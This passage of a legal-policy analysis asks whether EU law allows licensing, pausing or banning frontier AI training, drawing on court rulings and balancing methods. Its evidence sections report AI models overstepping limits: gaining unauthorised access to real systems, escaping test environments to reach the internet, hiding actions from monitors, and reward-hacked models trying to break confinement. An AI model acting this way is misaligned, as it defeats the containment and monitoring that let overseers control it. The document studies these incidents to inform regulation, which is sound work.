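The same frontier applies to measures other than tests. The disclosure duty is the mildest of the six measures. For each of the other five, the table lists the evidence that would show the measure does something the next milder one can't.

| Measure | Next milder measure | Evidence that the milder one falls short |
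|---|---|---|
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | Disclosure duty | Developers report dangerous abilities and release the models anyway |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Evaluations and safeguards | Outside testers keep getting past the safeguards |
| Licence before training | Restriction or withdrawal | Serious harm can occur before a model reaches the market |
| One-year pause | Licence | No developer can yet produce reliable evidence of safety, and a year of research could change that |
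| Indefinite ban | One-year pause | There is no good reason to expect a solution within any fixed period |

A heavier measure isn't always more effective. If the feared harm is an attack with a model that is already on sale, a pause on training would leave that model in use, while a restriction would remove it. The pause would then be more burdensome and achieve less, so there would be no reason to choose it over the restriction for that harm. An authority therefore has to compare measures separately for each harm.

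### When safeguards achieve as much as a pause

Evaluations and safeguards can protect as well as a pause if the evaluations detect the danger, the safeguards contain it, and the developer has time to react before any harm occurs. A pause would then add a large burden without adding protection. Events in 2026 cast doubt on all three conditions.

Tests can miss serious problems. After Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

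Containment can also fail. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, but OpenAI found no easy way for them to do this while hiding from its monitors.

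The third difficulty is timing. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI recognised that a model could take harmful actions by itself during internal development as well as after release. Astra was the first model the company classed as having a critical level of hacking ability. The attack on Hugging Face in July happened this way, during a test. Taking a model off the market can't prevent harm during development, so a measure that applies before or during training is easier to justify as necessary.

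There is also evidence that better safeguards help. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its confinement and attack other systems, while the company's released models misbehaved less. Anthropic concluded that its work on removing such flaws had probably prevented worse incidents. The experiment supports a duty to check training environments, which costs far less than a long pause. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and all the dangerous actions were simulated.

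Safeguards can be burdensome too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That is substantial, but the company can keep working under that burden.

Safeguards can be called less effective than a pause only if the pause itself would work. If it bound only some developers, others could catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limits on American computing power or research methods would therefore cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because Chinese progress would slow as well. If this is right,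 a pause in the United States could be suitable without an agreement with China. A pause that applied only to training inside the EU would be much harder to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and could train elsewhere.

### Whether voluntary pauses are an equally effective alternative

A company could accept that some pause is needed but say that developers will pause without a law. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. The details below come from the companies' own posts, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The last pause affected pretraining, the earlier and most expensive stage, which gives a model its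 basic abilities.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems |
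| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; it wanted better security and alignment |

These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop quickly and aim a pause at a particular problem. The developers acted without waiting for legislation, and OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

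There is much weaker evidence that voluntary pauses protect people as well as a legal duty would. The pauses were partial, and smaller training runs or research continued during several of them. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to restart. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August after strengthening its safeguards, and about three weeks later a research model reached the internet. A legal pause of the same length might not have had a better result, but an authority could have required outside checks before the restart.

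Outsiders have had little chance to make such checks. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary from Tech Trenches, makes a similar objection to Anthropic's latest delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The writer still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

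Competition is a further reason for doubt. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing the whole field. Amodei has since argued that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

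Anthropic's policy is an example of this pressure. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also argued that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strictest requirements might be impossible to meet without help from governments and other companies.

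Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still commits the company to delaying its most capable models, but only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, and it has not yet matched them. If a competitor is close behind and careless, which is when the public would most need a pause, Anthropic has not promised to stop, although it says it would strongly consider it.

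Anthropic's reason for the change was that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of development. This is a serious argument against relying on one company's restraint and for a rule that binds all of them. It also means that an authority should not treat the 2026 pauses as certain to happen again. Necessity depends on what companies will do when they have the most to lose by stopping, and their past conduct is only partial evidence of that.

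A milder alternative to a general pause would be a law requiring developers to stop when something specific goes wrong, such as a model escaping from its test environment, and to restart only after independent testers have confirmed the repair. This would make the best parts of the 2026 pauses compulsory and cost much less than halting every large training run for a year. It would fail to protect people if the first serious escape were irreversible. An authority that wanted a longer pause would therefore need evidence that developers might be unable to recover from the first escape.

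## Freedom to do business and freedom of research as limits

A developer that cannot point to an equally effective milder measure can still argue that a restriction on training takes away too much of its freedom. The Charter protects three rights that such a restriction would affect:

- Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, within the limits of EU law and of each country's own laws and practices.
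- Article 13 requires scientific research to be "free of constraint" and obliges public authorities to respect academic freedom.
- Article 17 protects the right to own, use and dispose of lawfully acquired possessions, including intellectual property.

Article 16 gives the weakest protection because its wording allows for regulation, while Article 13 has no such clause. Under Article 17, the state may regulate how people use their property as far as the general interest requires, but it may take property away only under a law, in the public interest and with fair compensation. A training ban would leave developers in possession of their chips and data centres, so it would probably count as a rule on use, which would give them no automatic claim to compensation.

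Any limit on these rights must meet the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter. The legislature must first write the limit into law. An official's private request that laboratories stop training would not meet this condition. A statute that banned "dangerous" training runs without defining them might not either, because developers could not tell what it forbade.

The limit must also respect the essence of the right, the core that the state may not remove however good its reason. If a measure removes that core, judges do not weigh its benefits against its burdens. In cases about business, they have looked for the essence by asking what the company could still do, before turning to the measure's aim and proportionality.

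### What the EU court has let legislators do to companies

In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a pay-television company's challenge to a rule on news reporting. Sky had bought the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football in Austria. EU law entitled other broadcasters to show short extracts in their news programmes, and Sky could charge them no more than the extra cost of giving them access. For ORF, the Austrian public broadcaster, that cost was zero.

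The Court rejected Sky's property claim without weighing anything. Sky had bought its rights in 2009, when EU law already provided for short news reports, so in the Court's view Sky had never acquired a right to charge whatever it liked for extracts. *Events of high interest, exclusive broadcasting rights and freedom of information* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2013) called this "a kind of logical inversion", because the Court had treated the limit Sky was contesting as proof that Sky had no property to protect. The objection is fair, but on the Court's reasoning, a company that had already trained a model when a restriction became law would have a stronger property claim than one that trained its model afterwards.

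The judges examined the freedom to conduct a business more fully. They accepted that the rule interfered with it, since Sky could no longer choose its customers or its price for these extracts. But Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights to others, so the essence of the freedom was intact. The judges also considered a milder rule, under which broadcasters would have paid a share of what Sky had spent on the rights. Under that rule, some broadcasters might have gone without the extracts, and fewer viewers would have seen the news. The legislature was therefore entitled to put the public's access to information above Sky's freedom of contract.

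The rules on electronic cigarettes are closer to what a legislature might do about AI, because electronic cigarettes might pose a risk to health and football extracts do not. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pillbox 38 (Judgment)* (2016), a British company that traded as Totally Wicked challenged the EU's 2014 rules on electronic cigarettes. The rules required manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a product and to supply data on its ingredients, emissions and toxicity. They also capped nicotine at 20 milligrams per millilitre, restricted the size of containers, banned most advertising and required yearly reports on sales.

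The World Health Organization had reported that some experts saw electronic cigarettes as a way to reduce smoking, while others feared they would make smoking seem normal again. It had identified some risks from nicotine, especially for children and pregnant women, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether the devices led people to take up tobacco. The judges held that in these circumstances the legislature had to take the precautionary principle into account.

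Pillbox described the notification duty as an authorisation scheme. The judges replied that it was "significantly less onerous", because a manufacturer only had to file the information and wait, without needing approval. The company suggested common technical standards as a milder alternative, but nobody had enough data to write them. It also said that a six-month wait would hold back innovation, but did not back this up. The judges observed that similar or stricter rules had not prevented innovation in medicines and medical devices.

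A disclosure duty for AI developers would be easy to defend in the same way. The answer about standards would also help a regulator. Researchers are still working out how to test advanced models reliably, and a legislature could hardly rely on standards that do not exist yet.

The judges upheld the nicotine cap partly because of the risk of poisoning. Pillbox had also written to the European Parliament that someone who smoked 20 cigarettes a day would need between 18 and 24 milligrams per millilitre, a range that included the cap. A company could still sell stronger liquids if it met the rules for medicines or medical devices. A legislature that capped training compute could likewise license larger runs that met stricter conditions.

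The ban on advertising electronic cigarettes interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, but it did not affect the essence of that freedom because companies could still make and sell the product. They could also keep using their brand names, which answered most of the claim that the ban violated their right to property. A regulator could use this reasoning to defend tests and safeguards for AI, but it would help much less in defending a ban on training, because a developer that may not train models cannot make its next product.

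Fedesa and Alpharma are closer on that point, since in both cases the judges upheld bans on the products themselves. But they ruled before the Charter became binding in December 2009, so they did not have to apply Article 52(1). A court today would probably still consider what a developer could do under a training ban, including selling its existing models and training smaller ones.

### When the research itself may be dangerous

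Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which had turned down the collider complaint, also ruled on research with uncertain risks in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010). The state government of Saxony-Anhalt wanted the court to strike down the Genetic Engineering Act, arguing in part that the Act made field trials of modified plants considerably harder, if not impossible, for universities and other research institutions.

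Scientists had to enter each experimental release in a public register at least three working days beforehand. Anyone growing modified plants approved for sale had to take precautions against their spread. People whose plants contaminated a neighbour's crop could have to compensate the neighbour even if they had done nothing wrong. If the contamination came from an experiment with an unapproved plant, the smallest detectable trace could be enough to make them liable.

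The judges thought the register restricted the freedom of research only slightly. The duty to take precautions restricted it more, because the duty affected which questions researchers could ask and how they could run their projects. The judges still upheld the duty because the constitution also protects life, health, property and nature.

On liability, the judges gave real weight to the scientists' interests. They said that research serves society best in the long run when it does not have to prove its usefulness, and that work on modified plants, including research into their dangers, benefits the public. But an experiment can cause harm, because scientists may not yet know how the organism behaves and may be unable to retrieve it once it has spread. The legislature could therefore hold researchers to the same strict liability as commercial growers. In its press release, *Application for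 judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that lawmakers have a particular duty of care while the long-term consequences remain scientifically unsettled.

This reasoning suits AI development quite well, because a model can also cause harm before it becomes a product, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. However, the German rules governed how scientists did research that the state otherwise allowed, so the judges did not have to consider a ban on a whole line of research. They stressed that the precautionary duty did not require absolute certainty, since such a requirement could in effect have prohibited the use of approved plants.

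The system they upheld was closer to a licence. Scientists needed authorisation to release a modified organism, and under EU law they could relax its containment only in steps, each after an evaluation of the previous one. A legislature could copy this for AI by allowing a larger training run only after developers had tested the previous model.

The ruling also bears on how much a disclosure duty should make public. Saxony-Anhalt argued that the register helped activists find and destroy experimental fields. The judges answered that such attacks had happened before the register existed and were a matter for the police. They also approved of the legislature's decision to publish the fields' locations online but give growers' names only to people with a justified interest. An AI regulator could similarly publish a summary and keep sensitive details confidential. The judges did not regard a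 field's location as a trade secret, because anyone could see the field. Details of how a company trained its model would deserve more protection, because outsiders usually cannot see them.

EU judges have said less about research than about business. Their main statement on research comes from a case about a 2017 Hungarian law that affected Central European University in Budapest. According to a Verfassungsblog post (2020) by a member of the university's staff, the law let foreign universities operate in Hungary only if they also operated in their home country and the Hungarian government had signed an agreement with that country. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the law breached the freedom to conduct a business, the freedom to found educational institutions and academic freedom.

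The judges held that academic freedom protects the autonomy of universities as well as what individual scholars say and publish, according to the European University Association's *Hungary EU court rules education amendments unlawful*. Kende and Puskas (2020) describe the judgment as the first in which a European court interpreted how far Article 13 protects educational institutions.

A government can therefore breach Article 13 without censoring any papers, by taking away the institution where researchers work. In Hungary, a university could not meet one of the conditions on its own, because that condition depended on an agreement between two governments. Developers could raise a similar objection to a training licence if no applicant could meet its conditions. The case offers little guidance on how much danger would justify a restriction, because the Hungarian government was not responding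 to a scientific risk. It also did not concern private companies' laboratories.

### Whether a training run is research or business

A large AI training run is usually both research and business. Engineers do not know in advance exactly what a larger model will be able to do, and finding out is a research question. But the company also pays for the run because it wants a product, and it may keep the results to itself.

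Article 13 does not limit scientific research to universities. The German judges said that the rules on modified plants had to respect the freedom of research unless they applied only to commercial or comparable activity, and that university experiments had protection in any case. They did not need to settle how much protection a company's laboratory has. The best approach is probably to recognise both rights and give the research side more weight the more a run contributes to knowledge that others can use. A company that published its methods and let outside scientists study the model would have a better claim than one that did neither. (In the United States, developers would probably invoke constitutional free speech instead.)

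Calling their work research would help companies less than they might hope, because the German judges used the same interests, such as life and health, to justify limits on both research and business. In a case about AI, the label would matter most if the judges had already found the arguments on both sides nearly equal.

A rule that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would exempt almost all university research. A university with 1,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would have to run every chip on one model for about 290 days to reach the threshold. Because a compute threshold exempts most academic work, it makes a restriction on training easier to reconcile with Article 13.

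Publicly funded researchers could reach 10^25 operations. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips and could perform that many in roughly 12 days on the same assumption. A legislature that wanted to protect academic work would therefore need to consider shared machines separately, and could offer a simpler licence for them under strict security.

Universities also study models that companies have built, and a training ban would eventually leave them without new ones. This would hurt research on both the safety and the uses of AI. But Article 13 mainly stops the state from interfering with scientists' work, and it hardly gives them a right to have a company build a model for them to study. A court would probably count the loss against the ban when balancing.

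### The research exemptions in the AI Act

EU legislators left most AI research outside the AI Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's experimental model would normally qualify, but a company that trained a model to sell it could not claim research as its sole purpose.

Article 2(8) is more useful to companies. It exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, whatever the developer's motive. Other EU law still applies to that work, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act can also impose a duty before release, since a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, and it may know this before training ends.

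This exemption fits the assumption that products become dangerous when people start using them. The attack on Hugging Face weakened that assumption. The rule on real-world testing probably would not cover such an incident, since OpenAI never meant the test to reach the outside world.

To license, pause or ban training, the legislature would therefore have to narrow Article 2(8) for large training runs. The Charter would not in itself prevent this, since the exemptions are a policy choice. The German ruling suggests that a legislature may subject researchers to the same duties as businesses when their experiments could endanger others. Keeping Article 2(6) for genuinely academic models would make the change easier to defend, provided that a company could not avoid a licence just by calling its product an experiment.

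### The duty to protect life

Article 52(1) of the Charter accepts the protection of other people's rights as a reason for limiting business or research. Those rights include the right to life under Article 2, which a legislature protects when it restricts AI training to prevent mass deaths. The judges in Pillbox went further and held that, once the legislature had serious scientific information about potential health risks, it was required to act in accordance with the precautionary principle.

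The most important recent case on this duty is the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individuals argued that their government was doing too little about global warming, which endangered their health. The law blog IISTL reports that the judges ruled for the association by 16 votes to one on the right to respect for private and family life.

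According to Essex Court Chambers' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2025), the judges required states to adopt, and apply in practice, rules capable of reducing the existing and "potentially irreversible, future effects" of climate change. Landmark Chambers' *Article 8 and climate change* reports that Switzerland had failed partly because it had not put figures on its limits for greenhouse gas emissions, for example through a carbon budget. It had also not acted in good time. The judges allowed states little freedom over whether to set serious climate goals, but more over the means of reaching them.

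If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a government could breach its duties by accepting a well-supported warning and then doing nothing, or by promising safety without setting any limit that outsiders could check. The judgment would give much weaker support to a claim that a government had to ban training, because a state could choose mandatory safeguards or licensing instead if they offered effective protection.

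The analogy is limited because the Swiss association relied on strong scientific evidence linking climate change to deaths, particularly among vulnerable people, and few scientists dispute the basic mechanism. There is no comparable evidence for human extinction through AI, although the evidence on cyberattacks is better. The German judges in the collider case also held that a state's duty to act arises only after someone has given a substantiated warning.

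The European Court of Human Rights rules on the duties of states under the European Convention on Human Rights, to which the EU is not a party. Its judgments still influence EU law, because Article 52(3) of the Charter gives rights that appear in both texts at least the protection they have under the Convention. The duty to protect life can also weigh against restrictions. If a training ban delayed treatments that would have saved patients, a developer could cite those patients' lives as well as its own losses.

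### How severely each measure interferes

The ratings below use three grades, as does the weight formula, a method some lawyers use to express balancing in numbers. An interference is light if people can carry on much as before, with some paperwork or delay. It is moderate if they may continue only under conditions set by the state, or if they lose one product or project for a time. It is serious if the state forbids an activity at the centre of the right for a long period.

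| Measure | Business | Research | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Light | Light | Light |
| Mandatory evaluations and safeguards | Moderate | Light | Light |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Moderate | Light | Moderate |
| Licence before training | Moderate | Moderate | Light |
| One-year pause | Serious | Moderate | Light |
| Indefinite ban | Serious | Serious | Moderate |

The disclosure duty resembles the German register and the notification duty in Pillbox. Its rating for interference with property would rise to moderate if companies had to publish trade secrets that they could have protected by reporting confidentially.

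Evaluations and safeguards cost more, and a company may have to delay a release or change its product. The German judges thought that the precautionary duties on genetically modified plants interfered considerably with growers' freedom to work. The effect on research is light if the duty applies only before release, since scientists can still choose what to investigate. It would be moderate if the duty also covered experiments during training.

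A company that has to withdraw a model loses a product and much of the model's commercial value, but it still owns the model and can keep studying it. The interference with its business would be serious if it depended on that one product. A temporary or partial restriction, such as switching off a dangerous function, would interfere less.

The rating for research rises under a licence because the state decides in advance whether an experiment may happen. The research and business ratings both assume that a careful developer can get approval. If nobody could produce the evidence the authority wanted, the licence would amount to a ban and should be rated the same. Property is less affected, because a refused applicant could still use its chips for other work.

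A one-year pause is a serious burden on business, even though companies could keep selling existing models. It applies even to a developer with good evidence of safety, and a year is long in an industry where companies' leads last months. The burden on research is moderate because scientists could still work on existing models and smaller training runs, and would know when the restriction would end. The burden on property is light because chips could still run existing models.

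An indefinite ban would close off a line of research, since nobody could find out what larger models would do. It would also permanently reduce the value of data centres that companies had built for training. These limits are serious, but they probably would not breach the essence of either freedom as long as developers could still sell existing models and scientists could train smaller ones. That could change if the threshold were low enough to cover ordinary university experiments, because many scientists could then do little work in their field.

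## Legal balancing and cost-benefit analysis when harm is irreversible

Requiring a licence before training an AI system would interfere moderately with business and research. To decide whether that burden is excessive, an authority must compare it with the danger the licence would reduce. Lawyers grade the burden and the danger and ask which is weightier. Economists multiply the probability of the harm by its size and compare the result with the cost of requiring the licence. The two methods can give very different answers when the feared harm is an irreversible disaster.

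### How much weighing EU law requires

The European Commission expects a comparison of acting with not acting over both the short and the long term, with an economic analysis where appropriate and possible. It added that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something it prioritizes, such as health. Scientists assessing the risk should also consider how long the damage would last and whether it is reversible.

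In BASF Agro (2018), the General Court of the European Union annulled restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide made by BASF. In August 2013 the European Commission had limited fipronil to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions, because of the risk to bees. According to the Court's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the Commission had not first compared the likely effects of acting and not acting on the various interests at stake. The judges held that this omission breached the precautionary principle itself.

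BASF won only part of its case. The judges left in place a ban on selling and sowing seeds treated with fipronil, because BASF did not market such seeds and so could not challenge the ban. According to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, the annulment made no difference to growers, because the company had decided not to renew its registration of fipronil as a seed treatment.

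On the same day, the General Court upheld the restrictions on neonicotinoids, although Bayer and Syngenta had also complained that there was no impact assessment. The Commission had done very little more in that case. The judges relied mainly on an internal note to the responsible Commissioner, dated five days after the European Food Safety Authority published its findings. An annex to the note summarised a study the companies had commissioned on how a ban would affect the economy, jobs and the environment. The court set a standard as low as the one in the Alpharma case. An authority must find out the likely effects and take them into account, but it does not need a formal report or a precise calculation. The judges reasoned that nobody would need the precautionary principle if all the consequences were known.

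The judges also accepted thin evidence about the costs. Several member states had already suspended some uses of the insecticides without reporting any harm to farming, and the judges let the Commission infer from this that the costs were small. Syngenta fairly objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The Commission has since raised its own standard, and its 2017 guidance calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that relies on precaution (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*).

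An authority that required licences for AI training would therefore risk annulment if it ignored the costs, but a short, honest review of them would probably be enough. Neither judgment explains how to weigh the costs against the danger.

### The weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, wanted to show that judges who balance interests can reason step by step and need not rely on intuition. He started from two rules. The more a measure harms one interest, the more important it must be to protect the other. And the more serious the interference, the more certain the facts behind it must be. Together they give a fraction:

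Weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the interest that the measure protects, and the bottom line the freedom that it limits.

- **I** is severity, scored 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. On the top line it is the severity of the harm if the authority does nothing, and on the bottom line the severity of the interference.
- **W** is how important the interest is in general, before anyone looks at the case. Lawyers often treat the two interests as equally important, and then W cancels out.
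- **R** is the reliability of the evidence, scored 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

The measure is justified if the result is above 1, and the burden is excessive if it is below 1. One of Alexy's examples is the duty to print health warnings on tobacco. The duty interferes lightly with the manufacturers' business, while smoking causes serious harm, and the evidence is reliable. The result is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, so the duty easily passes.

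A training licence is a closer case. The feared harm, such as an AI system that escapes control and kills many people, is serious and scores 4. The evidence is plausible but incomplete, so its reliability is 1/2, and the top line is 4 × 1/2 = 2. The interference is moderate and scores 2. Nobody doubts it would happen, so its reliability is 1, and the bottom line is 2 × 1 = 2. The result is 2/2 = 1.

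A tie of this kind leaves the choice to the legislature, so a court using the formula would accept either a licence or a decision not to introduce one. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, applies a simplified version of the formula to the EU AI Act and describes such ties as deadlocks that increase discretion. This fits the usual practice of EU judges, who already give legislators a lot of discretion, although the judges in these cases did not use numbers.

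The tie also depends on the scores chosen. If the authority relied on permanent loss of control, for which the evidence is weaker, a reliability of 1/4 would reduce the result to 1/2, and the licence would fail. If later incidents made the evidence reliable, the result would rise to 2. EU judges have repeatedly put health before economic considerations, and an authority that scored the general importance of life at 2 and that of business at 1 would also get a result of 2. A developer could reply that the severity score already reflects the importance of life, and that freedom of research deserves more weight than commercial freedom.

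A licence interferes moderately with both business and research, so developers might also want to add the two burdens together, which would double the denominator and reduce the result to 1/2. This would probably count one burden twice, because both scores describe the same delayed training run.

The formula has no separate term for how much of the danger the measure removes. A licence that prevented every disaster would score the same as one that prevented a fifth of them, unless the scorer lowered the 4. Lawyers consider effectiveness mainly at the earlier steps of suitability and necessity.

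### The break-even probability

Cost-benefit analysis includes the effectiveness of the measure directly. Suppose that a disaster has a probability *p* of happening in a given year and would cause a loss *L*. If a measure removes a share *e* of that risk, its expected benefit is *p* × *e* × *L* a year. The measure is worth its yearly cost *C* if the benefit is larger than the cost, which happens when *p* is above

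*p* = *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

This is the break-even probability. The authority can calculate it without knowing how likely the disaster is, and then has to judge only whether the true probability is higher or lower.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that the licence costs €10 billion a year, mostly in delayed products, and removes a fifth of the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. If the legislature values preventing each death at €4 million, the loss from such a disaster is €4 trillion. The licence would then prevent an average of 0.2 × €4 trillion = €800 billion of loss for each disaster that would otherwise have happened. It would break even if the probability of a disaster without the licence were 10 ÷ 800 = 1.25% a year, or 1 in 80. If the authority thought a disaster less likely than this, the licence would cost more than it was worth.

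Many lawyers dislike such calculations. Novelli and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis expresses everything in one unit, usually market prices, whereas the AI Act protects fundamental rights. They would use it only as preliminary information. They also tolerate some imbalance, treating a restriction as grossly disproportionate only when the interference weighs more than four times as much as the interest it protects. An authority that applied the same tolerance to money could spend up to €4 to avoid €1 of expected loss, which would cut the break-even probability from 1.25% to about 0.3%. This would be one way to follow the rule that health comes before economic considerations.

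### What happens when the loss grows

The table below applies both methods to the same licence for disasters of different sizes. The weight formula uses a reliability of 1/2 throughout.

| Disaster | Loss at €4 million per death | Break-even probability per year | Weight formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | €4 billion | None, because the cost always exceeds the benefit | 1 |
| 1 million deaths | €4 trillion | 1 in 80 | 1 |
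| A tenth of the world's population | About €3,200 trillion | About 1 in 64,000 | 1 |
| Everyone | About €32,000 trillion | About 1 in 640,000 | 1 |

The weight formula gives the same result every time because its scale stops at 4. A thousand deaths already count as serious, so human extinction cannot score higher. It would probably score lower overall, since the evidence for extinction is weaker and its reliability would be scored at 1/4. The formula would then favour the licence less strongly as a way to prevent extinction than as a way to prevent a much smaller disaster. The limit also means that plausible evidence, scored at 1/2, can never justify a serious interference, however many people are at risk, because 4 × 1/2 is less than the 4 given to the interference.

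Novelli and colleagues use a longer scale of 1, 2, 4 and 16. If extinction scored 16, even a reliability of 1/4 would give the licence a result of (16 × 1/4) ÷ 2 = 2. But they also score a prohibition at 16, so the extra grade would help developers who faced a ban as much as it helped the authority. There is no agreed reason for choosing 16 over 8 or 1,000, and the choice would often decide the case.

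Cost-benefit analysis has the opposite problem, because the break-even probability falls as the loss grows. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress estimate of about 1 in 2,400 a year is 27 times the break-even probability for a disaster of the size in the third row. On these figures, the licence would pay for itself if it removed only 0.75% of the risk.

This result depends on the licence reducing the risk. If developers trained their models outside the EU instead, the licence could remove almost none of the risk, and then no loss would be large enough to justify the cost. An authority concerned about a very large loss can therefore neglect to check whether the licence would work, which is the weakest part of its case.

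### The value of waiting for better evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the authority decides once. In practice it can learn more and decide again, unless it has already allowed something irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. It found that a decision-maker who compares only average outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, because that comparison leaves out the value of being able to change course, which economists call option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

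Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training run would bring €100 billion if the model proved safe and cause €300 billion of irreversible damage if it did not, and that the chance of damage is one in five. The average outcome of going ahead is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = €20 billion, so an authority that had to make a final decision immediately would allow the run. Now suppose that a year of research would reveal whether the model was safe, and that the delay would cost €10 billion. If the authority waited and allowed the run only if the model was safe, the average outcome would be 0.8 × 100 − 10 = €70 billion, so keeping the choice open is worth €50 billion more than allowing the run immediately.

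If the research revealed nothing, the authority would have lost €10 billion and would still have to decide on the old evidence. With these figures, waiting is better if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the research gives a clear answer. The Commission's demand for continued research matters because a halt to training has no option value if nobody learns anything during it.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a much more detailed model. He asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk of irreversible loss of control below about 1% without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year, which is how long he assumes a rival would take to catch up. In his scenario, safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times, and each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. The regulator could meet both limits only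 if safety research was at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

In Gan's model, a pause carries risk because the danger from existing AI models continues while it lasts. If safety research makes little progress, a long pause mainly adds months of exposure to that danger.

Option value lowers the break-even probability for the licence, because an applicant would have to produce safety evidence that other developers and the authority could learn from. If that knowledge was worth €4 billion a year, the net cost of the licence would fall to €6 billion, and the break-even probability would fall from 1.25% to 0.75%.

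### Fat tails and worst cases

The formula also assumes a single size of loss, although an AI disaster could kill a thousand people or a billion. Whether the largest disasters matter most depends on how quickly their probability falls as their size increases. If a disaster with 1,000 deaths has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only five times less likely, then the expected deaths per year are 10 from disasters of 1,000, 20 from disasters of 10,000, and 40 from disasters of 100,000. Larger disasters therefore add more to the total, and statisticians say such a distribution has a fat tail.

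In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people have too little experience of extreme warming to know how quickly the probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. He argued that this ignorance itself creates a fat tail, meaning that the probabilities fall slowly. Under his assumptions, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the risk unless economists set an upper limit on the loss, and the result then depends heavily on that limit. The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the unlimited result requires special assumptions, including that a person's loss grows without end as consumption approaches zero.

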